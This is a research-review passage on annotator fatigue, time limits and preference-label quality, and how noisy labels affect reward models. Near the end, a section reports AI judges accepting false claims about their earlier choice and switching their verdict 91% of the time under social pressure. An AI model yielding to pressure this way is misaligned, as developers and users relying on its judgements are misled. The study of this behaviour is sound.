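Majority votes seem to have been a good standard here. Hata and colleagues checked 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. Six months later, a new set of workers reproduced 99.3% of the decisions on another 15,000 items. The checkers' own scores are harder to interpret because each majority came from only three votes. If a checker's own vote was one of the three, each checker would have agreed with the majority 75% of the time even if all three had voted by coin toss, so 88% is less impressive than it looks.

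The results from Hata and colleagues are strong evidence that people don't wear out over weeks of simple labeling, but weak evidence about whether they tire a few hours into a session. The researchers measured each worker's progress as a percentage of all the tasks that worker ever did, so the halfway point could be one person's first task of the morning and another's last task of a long night. If accuracy fell every evening and recovered by the next day, these averages would stay flat.

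The table also leaves out most of the people who tried the work. Suppose 100 labelers start at 90% accuracy. Half of them tire, drop to 80%, and quit after 80 tasks, while the rest stay at 90%. A researcher who studies only those who complete at least 100 tasks will find no decline. This omission matters less to the developer for image descriptions, where the long-term workers produced 94.5% of the data. In the checking job they produced 66.3%, so about a third of the data came from people whose accuracy over time the analysis didn't cover.

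Hata and colleagues suggest that workers stayed accurate partly because they could take a break or leave whenever they felt tired. If so, the result applies more to labelers who set their own hours than to those who have to finish a shift.

### What steady accuracy can hide

Some workers started putting in less effort in a way that did not show up in the accuracy scores. Hata and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in a worker's writing that were distinct. Over a worker's time on the job, this share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most people's writing became only slightly more repetitive, but about 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers settled into stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. Their sentences were true, so other workers voted them correct.

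Accuracy scores would also miss a labeler who always chose the chatbot answer with more headings, as long as that answer was usually the better one.

To find out why workers were so consistent, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 people. Each task contained 58 image descriptions to check, including three planted ones with known answers. The system could reject the work of anyone whose score on the last 30 planted items fell below a cutoff, which was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. Half the workers could see their score.

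Accuracy under the lenient rule averaged 93.6% when workers could see their scores and 93.3% when they couldn't, compared with 95.2% and 94.2% under the strict rule. These differences could have been due to chance. If people did only as much as they had to, accuracy under the lenient rule should have drifted down toward 70%. The rule did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see their scores under the strict rule, 200 stopped once they fell below the cutoff. Under the lenient rule, almost everyone who fell below the cutoff carried on.

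The planted items were deliberately easy, so the experiment mainly rules out gross carelessness. One paired the words "a very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress, which a barely attentive worker could reject. Rejected work also lowers the approval rating that people need to get other jobs on the site, so even workers under the lenient rule had a reason to be careful. Still, the result shows that data on who quits can mislead. A manager who saw 200 of 267 people quit might blame exhaustion, when they were avoiding a rule they didn't expect to meet.

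Workers were so consistent that their early work predicted their later work. Hata and colleagues used question writers' accuracy on their first five tasks to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. The average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a guess that everyone would perform at the overall average. Each task required 14 questions with answers, so the prediction was based on 70 question-answer pairs, or about 20 minutes of work. A developer can use a short trial to find accurate labelers, but the analysis covered only writers who stayed for at least 200 tasks, so it doesn't show that a trial can identify those who will tire and leave.

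### Three students and 3,565 tweets

The pattern in a much smaller record looks more like fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language all three spoke natively. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they labeled seven batches of 500 between March and May.

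Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last. If the calculation counted all five labels, any two students agreed on about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

The students' average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The chance of giving the same label twice in a row therefore rose from roughly 30% to 45%. The increase was steady for two of the students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as "autopilot", meaning the students had stopped thinking about each tweet.

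But careful annotators also produce runs of the same label, since neutral tweets often follow one another. If tweets with the final dataset's mix of labels arrived in random order, a perfect annotator would produce an average run of 1.6. The early runs were slightly shorter than that and the late ones slightly longer. If the last batches had contained 5% positive tweets, 35% negative and 60% neutral, perfect labeling would have given an average run of 1.9. A better test would be to shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs were longer than the shuffled ones.

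The drop in agreement also has rival explanations. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The average gap grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and distinguished negative from neutral in the same way. They also note that later batches coincided with tests, deadlines and preparation for the end of the semester, which would explain why the students spread their work out.

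The figure of 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. To label the same tweet within a minute, all three students must have been working through the batch in step. They couldn't see one another's labels, but the timestamps can't rule out that they talked. If they did, the early agreement was inflated, and the later figures may be the normal level of agreement for three people working alone.

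Abdulmumin and colleagues argue that harder tweets did not cause the drop in agreement, because agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently software identified its language. But neither measure detects irony or indirect criticism, which they name as the source of the confusion between negative and neutral. The drop did not coincide with the largest change in labeling speed either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had leveled off.

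High agreement can also mislead, because three exhausted annotators who mark everything neutral will agree perfectly. To tell whether labels are getting worse, a developer needs some items whose difficulty stays the same. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators relabel a small fixed set at the start of every batch. Their own data can't separate fatigue from scheduling because they had only three annotators, all at one university with the same exam calendar.

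### From parole judges to telephone nurses

The popular belief that people decide worse as the day wears on owes much to a study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They examined more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to the Columbia Business School press release *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Prisoners succeeded in 65% of cases just after a snack or lunch break, and their chances fell as the next break approached. The researchers attributed this to "decision fatigue", the idea that each decision uses up mental effort and pushes people toward easy or cautious choices.

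The parole researchers assumed that cases came up in an effectively random order. Critics who interviewed people involved in the hearings learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, usually went last. Approvals could therefore have declined before each break even if the judges never tired. The study is still influential, and *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites it among the evidence that long mental effort lowers the quality of decisions.

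Helpline nurses provide a better test because nobody sorts the callers by the strength of their case. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line. After most calls, the nurse rates how urgently the patient needs care, from "wait" to "immediately". In a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse takes about 21 calls.

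The study was a Registered Report, so the journal approved the hypotheses and methods in advance. Andersson and colleagues had developed their tests on an earlier set of 203,100 calls and got access to the new data only after approval. This prevented them from trying many definitions of fatigue and reporting the one that worked, a practice they consider the main weakness of earlier research.

They predicted that tired nurses would fall back more often on their usual rating for that type of complaint, and that they would give higher ratings to be safe. They tested both predictions in two situations:

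- Between 1 and 5 in the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift take calls from the same queue as nurses who have just arrived. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4 calls for the others.
- Some nurses take at least five calls in quick succession, rest for 8 to 40 minutes, and then take at least five more. Here the researchers compared calls before the break with calls after it.

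| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Difference in urgency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 higher (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 times as high (0.77 to 1.06) | 0.04 lower (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. Fatigue should have produced odds above 1 and higher urgency in both rows, but the differences were small, and those around breaks were in the opposite direction.

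Andersson and colleagues report that in all four tests the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, overstates the evidence against an effect. It depends on how large an effect the researchers treat as possible, and they allowed for enormous ones, which makes any small effect look like evidence of no effect. In the comparison of urgency between the two shifts, for example, the published estimate is about as likely with a fatigue effect as without one if the calculation instead assumes that effects would mostly be within 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study was designed to detect.

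Given the study's intervals, a morning of calls is unlikely to have raised urgency ratings by more than about 0.15 points on the five-point scale. A nurse who gives the usual rating half the time when fresh is also unlikely to give it more than about 55% of the time when tired. So the study rules out a large shift in how nurses decide, but not a slight one.

It also didn't measure whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse who rated some patients too high and as many others too low would leave the average unchanged. Software guided the nurses through the symptoms, which may have kept tired nurses from taking shortcuts. Labelers may have nothing similar, and many make far more than 21 judgements a day.

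### How a log can imitate fatigue

In the Swedish data, the share of calls that nurses gave the highest urgency rating also rose through the day, from 14.8% at around eight in the morning to 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the rise probably came more from changes in who was calling than from fatigue in the nurses. When clinics close, for example, people with minor complaints may wait until morning while those with serious problems still call.

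Labeling logs can mislead in the same way. A company may release urgent or unusual projects late in the day, or send its hardest queries to its most experienced people, who also work the longest hours. Late answers would then look worse even if nobody tired. The company could avoid this by copying the overlapping shifts, staggering the start times of two groups and assigning queries to them at random while both are working. It could also include some queries with known answers to measure accuracy directly, which the nurse study did not do.

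*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), an earlier study of a similar helpline, did find an effect. It analyzed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 line. The odds that a nurse would send the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with every call since the last break. The odds were 49% higher on average just before a break than just after the previous one. At that rate, a nurse who referred 40% of callers just after a break would refer about 50% just before the next. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

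The two studies agree that a long shift in itself has little effect, but disagree about breaks. They measured different decisions, so both could be right. The Swedish result deserves more weight because the researchers set the rules for choosing calls before the study and compared calls close together in time. However, its break comparison included only about 75 nurses, all of whom worked through calls with almost no pause.

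The wider medical literature is just as divided. Maier, Powell and colleagues searched eight databases for their *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (2025) and found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers had found a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they tested for decision fatigue.

That is far more than the 5% or so that chance alone would produce, so something in these settings often changes over time. But 45% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often fatigue occurs, because small studies can miss a true effect and a change in the patients can look like fatigue. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly, so positive results from different studies may not mean the same thing.

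### Deadlines, pay and monitoring

Labelers can also give careless answers when they aren't tired. If a task takes eight minutes to do properly and the employer allows five, a labeler has to rush the first task of the day as much as the last. Comparing early and late answers would then show no fatigue, because the answers would be equally poor all day.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes such conditions in the United States, based on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The report's publishers have an interest in the findings. AWU-CWA, the Alphabet Workers Union, organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and it promoted the report as documenting "precarious working conditions" (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The team recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints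 were probably more likely to take part. The percentages therefore don't represent US data workers in general.

Among the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said that they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently every week. Developers would be wrong to count these skips as choice overload or fatigue, since time limits caused them.

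In the interviews, workers described how time limits affect their pay. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, said they had five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for only five. A former worker at Outlier, a labeling platform, said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. Under that rule, a labeler who is still unsure after 55 minutes has a strong reason to submit a guess.

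Pay per task creates a milder version of the same incentive. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, quotes a Venezuelan labeler in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At 10 cents a task, doing two tasks a minute instead of one raises hourly pay from $6 to $12. A Kenyan labor organizer in the same report describes 20-hour days. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, told AFP that it pays at least the local minimum wage and that workers can stop a task whenever they choose.

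Monitoring makes it harder to slow down. One fact-checker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer closely tracked a strict handling time of five minutes per task. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and 31% had been suspended at some point. Workers who don't know how an employer weighs speed against accuracy may concentrate on speed, because they can see the timer but not their mistakes. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) reports an agreement that limits monitoring of Google Help staff at Accenture, though those workers were not strictly labelers.

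Germany's development agency, GIZ, has also raised concerns about these conditions. Its report *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) drew on consultations in Asia and Africa and recommended fair employment protections and health standards for high-risk data work. Neither GIZ's recommendations nor the union's survey can establish how much accuracy suffers, because that requires checking the labels.

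Employers can also remove the option to skip. Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models were once told to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Android Authority reported that the rule changed in late 2024, and raters were told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Such a change lowers the skip rate without improving raters' understanding, so a researcher can't compare skip rates across 2024 and 2025 without knowing about the rule.

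### Dog breeds in a tenth of a second

In an experiment on how time limits affect accuracy, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025, *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*) asked 30 crowd workers to identify the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, depending on the worker's group, but workers could take as long as they liked to answer. The researchers wanted to know whether a fixed viewing time could make flat-rate pay fairer, since everyone would then spend about the same time on a task.

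After the researchers merged two breeds that people often confused, average accuracy was 88.3% with a limit of 100 milliseconds, 97.8% with 1,000 and 96.0% with 2,500. The shortest limit clearly reduced accuracy. The small drop from 1,000 to 2,500 milliseconds could reflect boredom, as Lim and colleagues suggest, or just differences between two groups of ten people. Four workers in the 2,500-millisecond group complained that they had to wait too long.

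The short time limit reduced accuracy most on photographs where the dog appeared small, from 95.0% at 1,000 milliseconds to 68.8% at 100. For a labeler reading chatbot answers, a comparable detail might be a single wrong number late in a long answer.

Combining several people's answers corrected most of the mistakes but left some photographs without a reliable label. When Lim and colleagues sampled three workers and kept only the photographs on which the workers agreed strongly enough, over 99% of the remaining labels were correct in every group. But only 161 of the 250 photographs passed in the fastest group, compared with 212 in the middle group. A developer who dropped the rest would lose mainly difficult images, creating the same bias as skipped queries.

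Lim and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy over the test, although accuracy dipped at about the same point for two of the five workers they plotted from the fastest group. The session took less than 45 minutes, so this is weak evidence about a working day.

They also conclude that workers prefer shorter limits, but their evidence is unsound. The questions were about how people felt in general, not about the task. The reported test statistic is 737, but it can't exceed 29 with 30 independent people, so they must have counted the same people many times.

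For comparison, Lim and colleagues used an earlier dataset in which about 2,500 people labeled simpler images with no time limit. About 95% of them took longer, on average, on the images they got wrong than on those they got right. Long response times in that dataset were mostly a sign of difficulty, so a company that treats slow answers as careful ones could trust its worst labels.

Lim and colleagues don't recommend simply extending their method to longer material. Workers can rest between images when the limit is a second or two, but a limit of several minutes on a long document would keep them at the screen until the time ran out. They also warn against letting a task expire without pay, which the former Outlier worker described.

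## Studies of human preference labels for language models

Two chatbot answers may each suit different readers, so researchers who study preference labels can't simply count mistakes, as they could if people were labeling photographs of dogs by breed. Some have secretly altered people's choices to see who notices. Others have looked for people who contradict themselves, or recorded which words people read. Most of these studies use short sessions, so they reveal more about how attentively people label than about how they tire.

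### Choices swapped after the fact

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels that Anthropic collected. For half of the choices, a new page then showed one answer as the person's selection and asked for a written reason. On four of these pages, Wu showed the answer the person had rejected.

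Wu's participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". In the best-known experiments, people defended choosing a face they had not chosen. One of Wu's participants had picked a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When it was swapped for an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

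The software recorded the choice before the swap, so the swap didn't make any labels wrong. Wu tested whether people remember and check what they chose, which is different from reading attentively while choosing. Someone could read both answers carefully, pick the better one and forget the wording a moment later, especially because the page no longer showed the two side by side.

The written reasons also suggest that people remembered more than the 91% of missed swaps implies:

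| What the person wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fits the answer they really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| A vague reason that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 cases, people gave a reason that matched their original choice, so they may have remembered that choice and barely looked at the new page. Only 42 reasons were clearly based on the swapped answer. Wu's strict scoring also counted participants as failing to notice if they wrote that the displayed answer was poor but didn't add that they had not picked it. Paid participants have little to gain from telling a researcher that the page seems broken, and nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

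The 71 vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", look most like satisficing (giving an answer that is just good enough). But when people didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, their reasons were about as long as their reasons for choices they had actually made, and took about as long to write. A developer who asks labelers to justify their choices would therefore struggle to spot careless labels from the length of the justification or the time spent on it.

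### Disagreement that isn't carelessness

Wu's participants picked the same answer as the original labelers on 56.1% of pairs, where chance agreement would be 50%. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with those labelers about 63% of the time. If every pair has a better answer, and two people are equally accurate and make errors independently, 56.1% agreement implies that each person is right about 67% of the time, and 63% agreement implies about 75%.

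In many pairs, there may be no better answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They found real disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after excluding pairs on which everyone had called a tie or had only a slight preference.

They then read a sample of these pairs to work out the causes. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. For example, a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift received one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Either could be better, depending on how much advice the reader wanted.

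Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the labelers. A labeler who picks the longer answer because checking it is too much work gives the same label as one who enjoys detail. A developer who sees agreement fall late in a shift would have to check whether the later prompts left more room for taste before attributing the drop to fatigue.

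### What people read before they choose

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) observed how people read by blurring all the text on the screen except the part near the mouse cursor. The 300 participants each compared 10 pairs of answers, also from HH-RLHF, and three people compared each pair. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words.

In 54% of comparisons, people reread some of the text, most often in the answer they would choose. They also skipped words, mainly near the ends of answers, with an average of about 22 skipped in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Many people apparently made up their minds partway through.

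De Langis and colleagues found that people who disagreed about a pair of answers were more likely to have gone back and forth between them than people who agreed, and read about 7% more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word instead of 315. People who agreed were more likely to have re-read something. Difficult pairs probably slow people down and lead them to disagree. Similarly, in the dataset that Lim and colleagues used, people took longer over the images they got wrong. A developer who discards fast labels and trusts slow ones could therefore favor the least reliable labels.

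The differences are small, and the statistical tests treated the comparisons as independent even though each person contributed ten. People who agreed had read 58% of the words on average and people who disagreed 57%, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because if all three readers skip the last paragraph, they can agree perfectly and still miss a mistake in it.

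Ten pairs of this length are too few to show fatigue, and real comparisons can take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labelers took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. At that pace, a labeler would finish fewer than 70 comparisons in eight hours. Mouse tracking over a full day of labeling could show whether people stop reading earlier as they tire, although some participants complained that the tracking slowed them down.

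### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't record genuine preferences. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was. They used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Comparing each person's scores with their own avoids the problem that tastes differ between people.

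By this rule, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for nearly the same help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The overall figure for PluriHarms needs careful interpretation because it covers only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. Someone who scored the worse prompt 20 points higher was arguably right, yet their detailed analysis classes this response as "marginally inconsistent". The three pairs with equivalent meanings give firmer evidence of inconsistency, with 16.7% of people's paired scores differing by more than 30 points.

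Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms raters by consistency, and the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but the results section gives them as the gap between the two halves. If both halves had given the same number of scores, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

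The scale itself could lead more consistent raters to give higher harm scores, even if careful people don't see more harm. Someone who scores every prompt above 90 can never contradict themselves by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale can. Krosnick lists giving every item the same score among the shortcuts he calls strong satisficing. A filter for inconsistency would keep a rater who gave every prompt the same high score, and might remove a more thoughtful one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

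They also consider whether simple inattention explains the contradictions. They answer that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and the type of content. That is a fair reply to the idea that a few people weren't reading, but a weaker one to fatigue. A tired person can pass an obvious check and still read less closely, and the results don't show whether contradictions became more common as people worked.

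### When the screen offers a tie

Some contradictions may come from making people choose when they see no difference. People often declare a tie when they can. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analyzed about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote on the answers. In each of three datasets, roughly 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. In a much smaller study, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good. If these figures are typical, people who have no tie button must choose between answers they see as equal in about a third of comparisons.

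The number of ties also depends on the instructions. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 people with teaching experience compare excerpts from math tutoring by humans and by an AI system. Each person judged 30 pairs on four qualities, making 120 judgements in 45 to 60 minutes. Because some excerpts were too short to judge, people could answer "Both are Equal", but the researchers asked them to use it "sparingly". A low number of ties therefore partly reflects how well people follow that instruction. Three AI judges never chose a tie, although their preference sometimes reversed when the researchers swapped the order of the two excerpts.

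A tie could be an honest judgement or a quick way to get to the next query. If people used ties to avoid hard reading, ties should be most common on difficult questions. Tang and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4.1 rate a sample of questions, found no such pattern. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, perhaps because both chatbots got the answer right. But visitors to the site choose their own questions and can leave at any time, so this doesn't show how paid labelers use ties late in a shift.

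Draws were nearly as common between chatbots with very different overall ratings as between closely matched ones. The rating systems that Tang and colleagues studied move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. When the researchers left out these updates, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3% depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help.

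This is a good reason to stop treating a tie as proof that two chatbots are equally capable, but it doesn't justify dropping ties when training a reward model, which scores individual answers. If a strong chatbot and a weak one both correctly name the capital of France, a tie is an accurate judgement of their answers, even though it reveals little about the chatbots.

Ordinary reward models handle ties poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority labels from MultiPref and tested it on new pairs. When people had agreed on a winner, the model gave the higher-scoring answer a 79% chance of winning on average. When most people had called a tie, the average was still 66%. In Bradley–Terry terms, this corresponds to a score gap for ties about half as large as for clear preferences, when ideally it would be zero. Some excess over 50% is unavoidable because the calculation always uses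 the higher-scoring answer.

Training on every person's label instead of the majority's lowered the figure for ties to 58%, but also lowered the figure for clear preferences to 67%. A model with an explicit probability of a tie might separate ties from clear preferences better. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the standard method often gives tied pairs large score gaps, and that training with such a model pulls those gaps toward zero. Liu and colleagues had to use language models to label ties when they tested the idea on chatbots, but MultiPref now contains ties labeled by people.

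### People who refuse to compare

ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two responses and asks which they prefer, and some people avoid the comparison. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user writes, "I simply delete the chat when this appears." The user is complaining about testing a product without pay, so the post isn't evidence of overload or fatigue. In another post, *Stupid Feature*, a user objects to choosing between two wrong answers, and in one case between two identical ones.

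These anecdotes can't show how many people refuse. Skip rates would, but published ones are hard to find, and neither Wu nor Tang and colleagues give one. The nearest figure comes from de Langis and colleagues, who discarded 1.9% of comparisons because the participant had read less than a tenth of the words. They suggest that some of these participants may have moved on by accident, since they couldn't go back.

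### Training on wrong labels

Careless labels matter less if reward models can tolerate them. To test whether they can, Wu reversed randomly chosen labels among the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and evaluated them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

Accuracy here is how often the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. The reward margin is how much higher that score is on average. The margin halved when Wu had reversed 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one, but accuracy barely moved. For the smaller model, the results were:

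| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs on which the model's pick changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of the contrast. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time, which implies a score gap of 1. If 16.3% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins only 66% of the time, and the model learns a gap of 0.64. The model still scores A higher because A still wins more often than it loses. With unlimited data, random reversals would not reduce accuracy until they reached half of the labels. The formula also implies that, for most realistic gaps, the margin should halve when between 15% and 25% of labels are reversed. The smaller model's result roughly matches this prediction, and the larger model was less affected.

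A smaller margin does little harm if the ranking of answers stays the same, but with limited data, some rankings change. The last column of the table shows how often a model disagreed with the one trained on the original labels, although any two training runs would differ on some pairs.

The reward models also relied more on length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information, but length still partly predicted how the model ranked answers (rank correlation 0.39). In this experiment, bad labels strengthened the reward model's preference for long answers without labelers needing to favor them.

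To see how this would affect a chatbot, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The picks' advantage over a random answer shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and disappeared when half were reversed. Yet every model's own scores for its picks kept rising when it had more answers to pick from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think selection was working. Wu could detect even 10% reversals by comparing several models with models trained on clean labels, but a developer usually has none of the latter.

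### Mistakes on close pairs

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. In a further test, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of training pairs with the largest reward margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's pick changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

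Tired labelers may fail first on close pairs, though this is an assumption, and none of Wu's reversed labels came from a tired person. If so, fatigue would cause the more damaging kind of mistake, and a developer who checked for it with easy test questions would find nothing wrong.

There are reasons to doubt this assumption. Wu's evidence linking close pairs to choice blindness comes from AI judges, not from the 50 people. If fatigue lowers β, accuracy falls most on moderately clear pairs, not on the closest ones. Clayton and colleagues also found no consistent link between similar alternatives and unreliable answers in realistic surveys.

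Wu's test also distorts the labels more than fatigue would, because it reverses every label on the closest pairs and so trains the model on false preferences. Someone too tired to judge a close pair would probably guess, and a guess matches the careful label about half the time. Guessing on all of the closest 30% of pairs would remove the information in those pairs but reverse only about 15% of all labels.

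Wrong labels on clear pairs did surprisingly little damage. During training, the size of each correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected. If the model gave the better answer an 88% chance, a wrong label produces a correction proportional to 0.88, compared with 0.55 if the chance was 55%. Wrong labels on clear pairs should therefore have a larger effect. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply most of what the model learns, which is reasonable for correct labels but doesn't explain why so many large, wrong corrections didn't do more harm. Another team should repeat the test before developers use it to decide which labels to check.

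### AI judges in the same test

AI judges are an obvious substitute for human labelers because they don't get tired. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that GPT-4 agreed with human labelers 65% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with each other (66%). To make their simulated labelers behave more like people, they reversed 25% of the choices at random. Like B-Pref's simulated teachers, these labelers made inconsistent choices but did not get tired.

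Wu gave 15 AI judges a version of the swap test by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the AI judges could still read the earlier conversation. When that conversation contained only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six judges still rejected nearly every false claim.

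Social pressure worked much better. When Wu told the judges that the other answer was better and asked them to reconsider, the median judge switched its choice 91% of the time. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Session length and the number of answers

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned session lengths to people who compare chatbot answers. Existing data can't easily replace such an experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task. They propose looking for drift in each labeler's choices within a session, while accounting for changes in the prompts, the chatbot and the instructions.

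Their main concern is that distressing material changes what labelers prefer, but their arithmetic applies equally to fatigue. If a fifth of the labels come from tired people who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the longer of two equally good answers, the longer answer wins 53% of the time overall instead of 50%. The reward model then learns a reward gap of 0.12 in favor of the longer answer. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of this false gap more precise but doesn't remove the gap.

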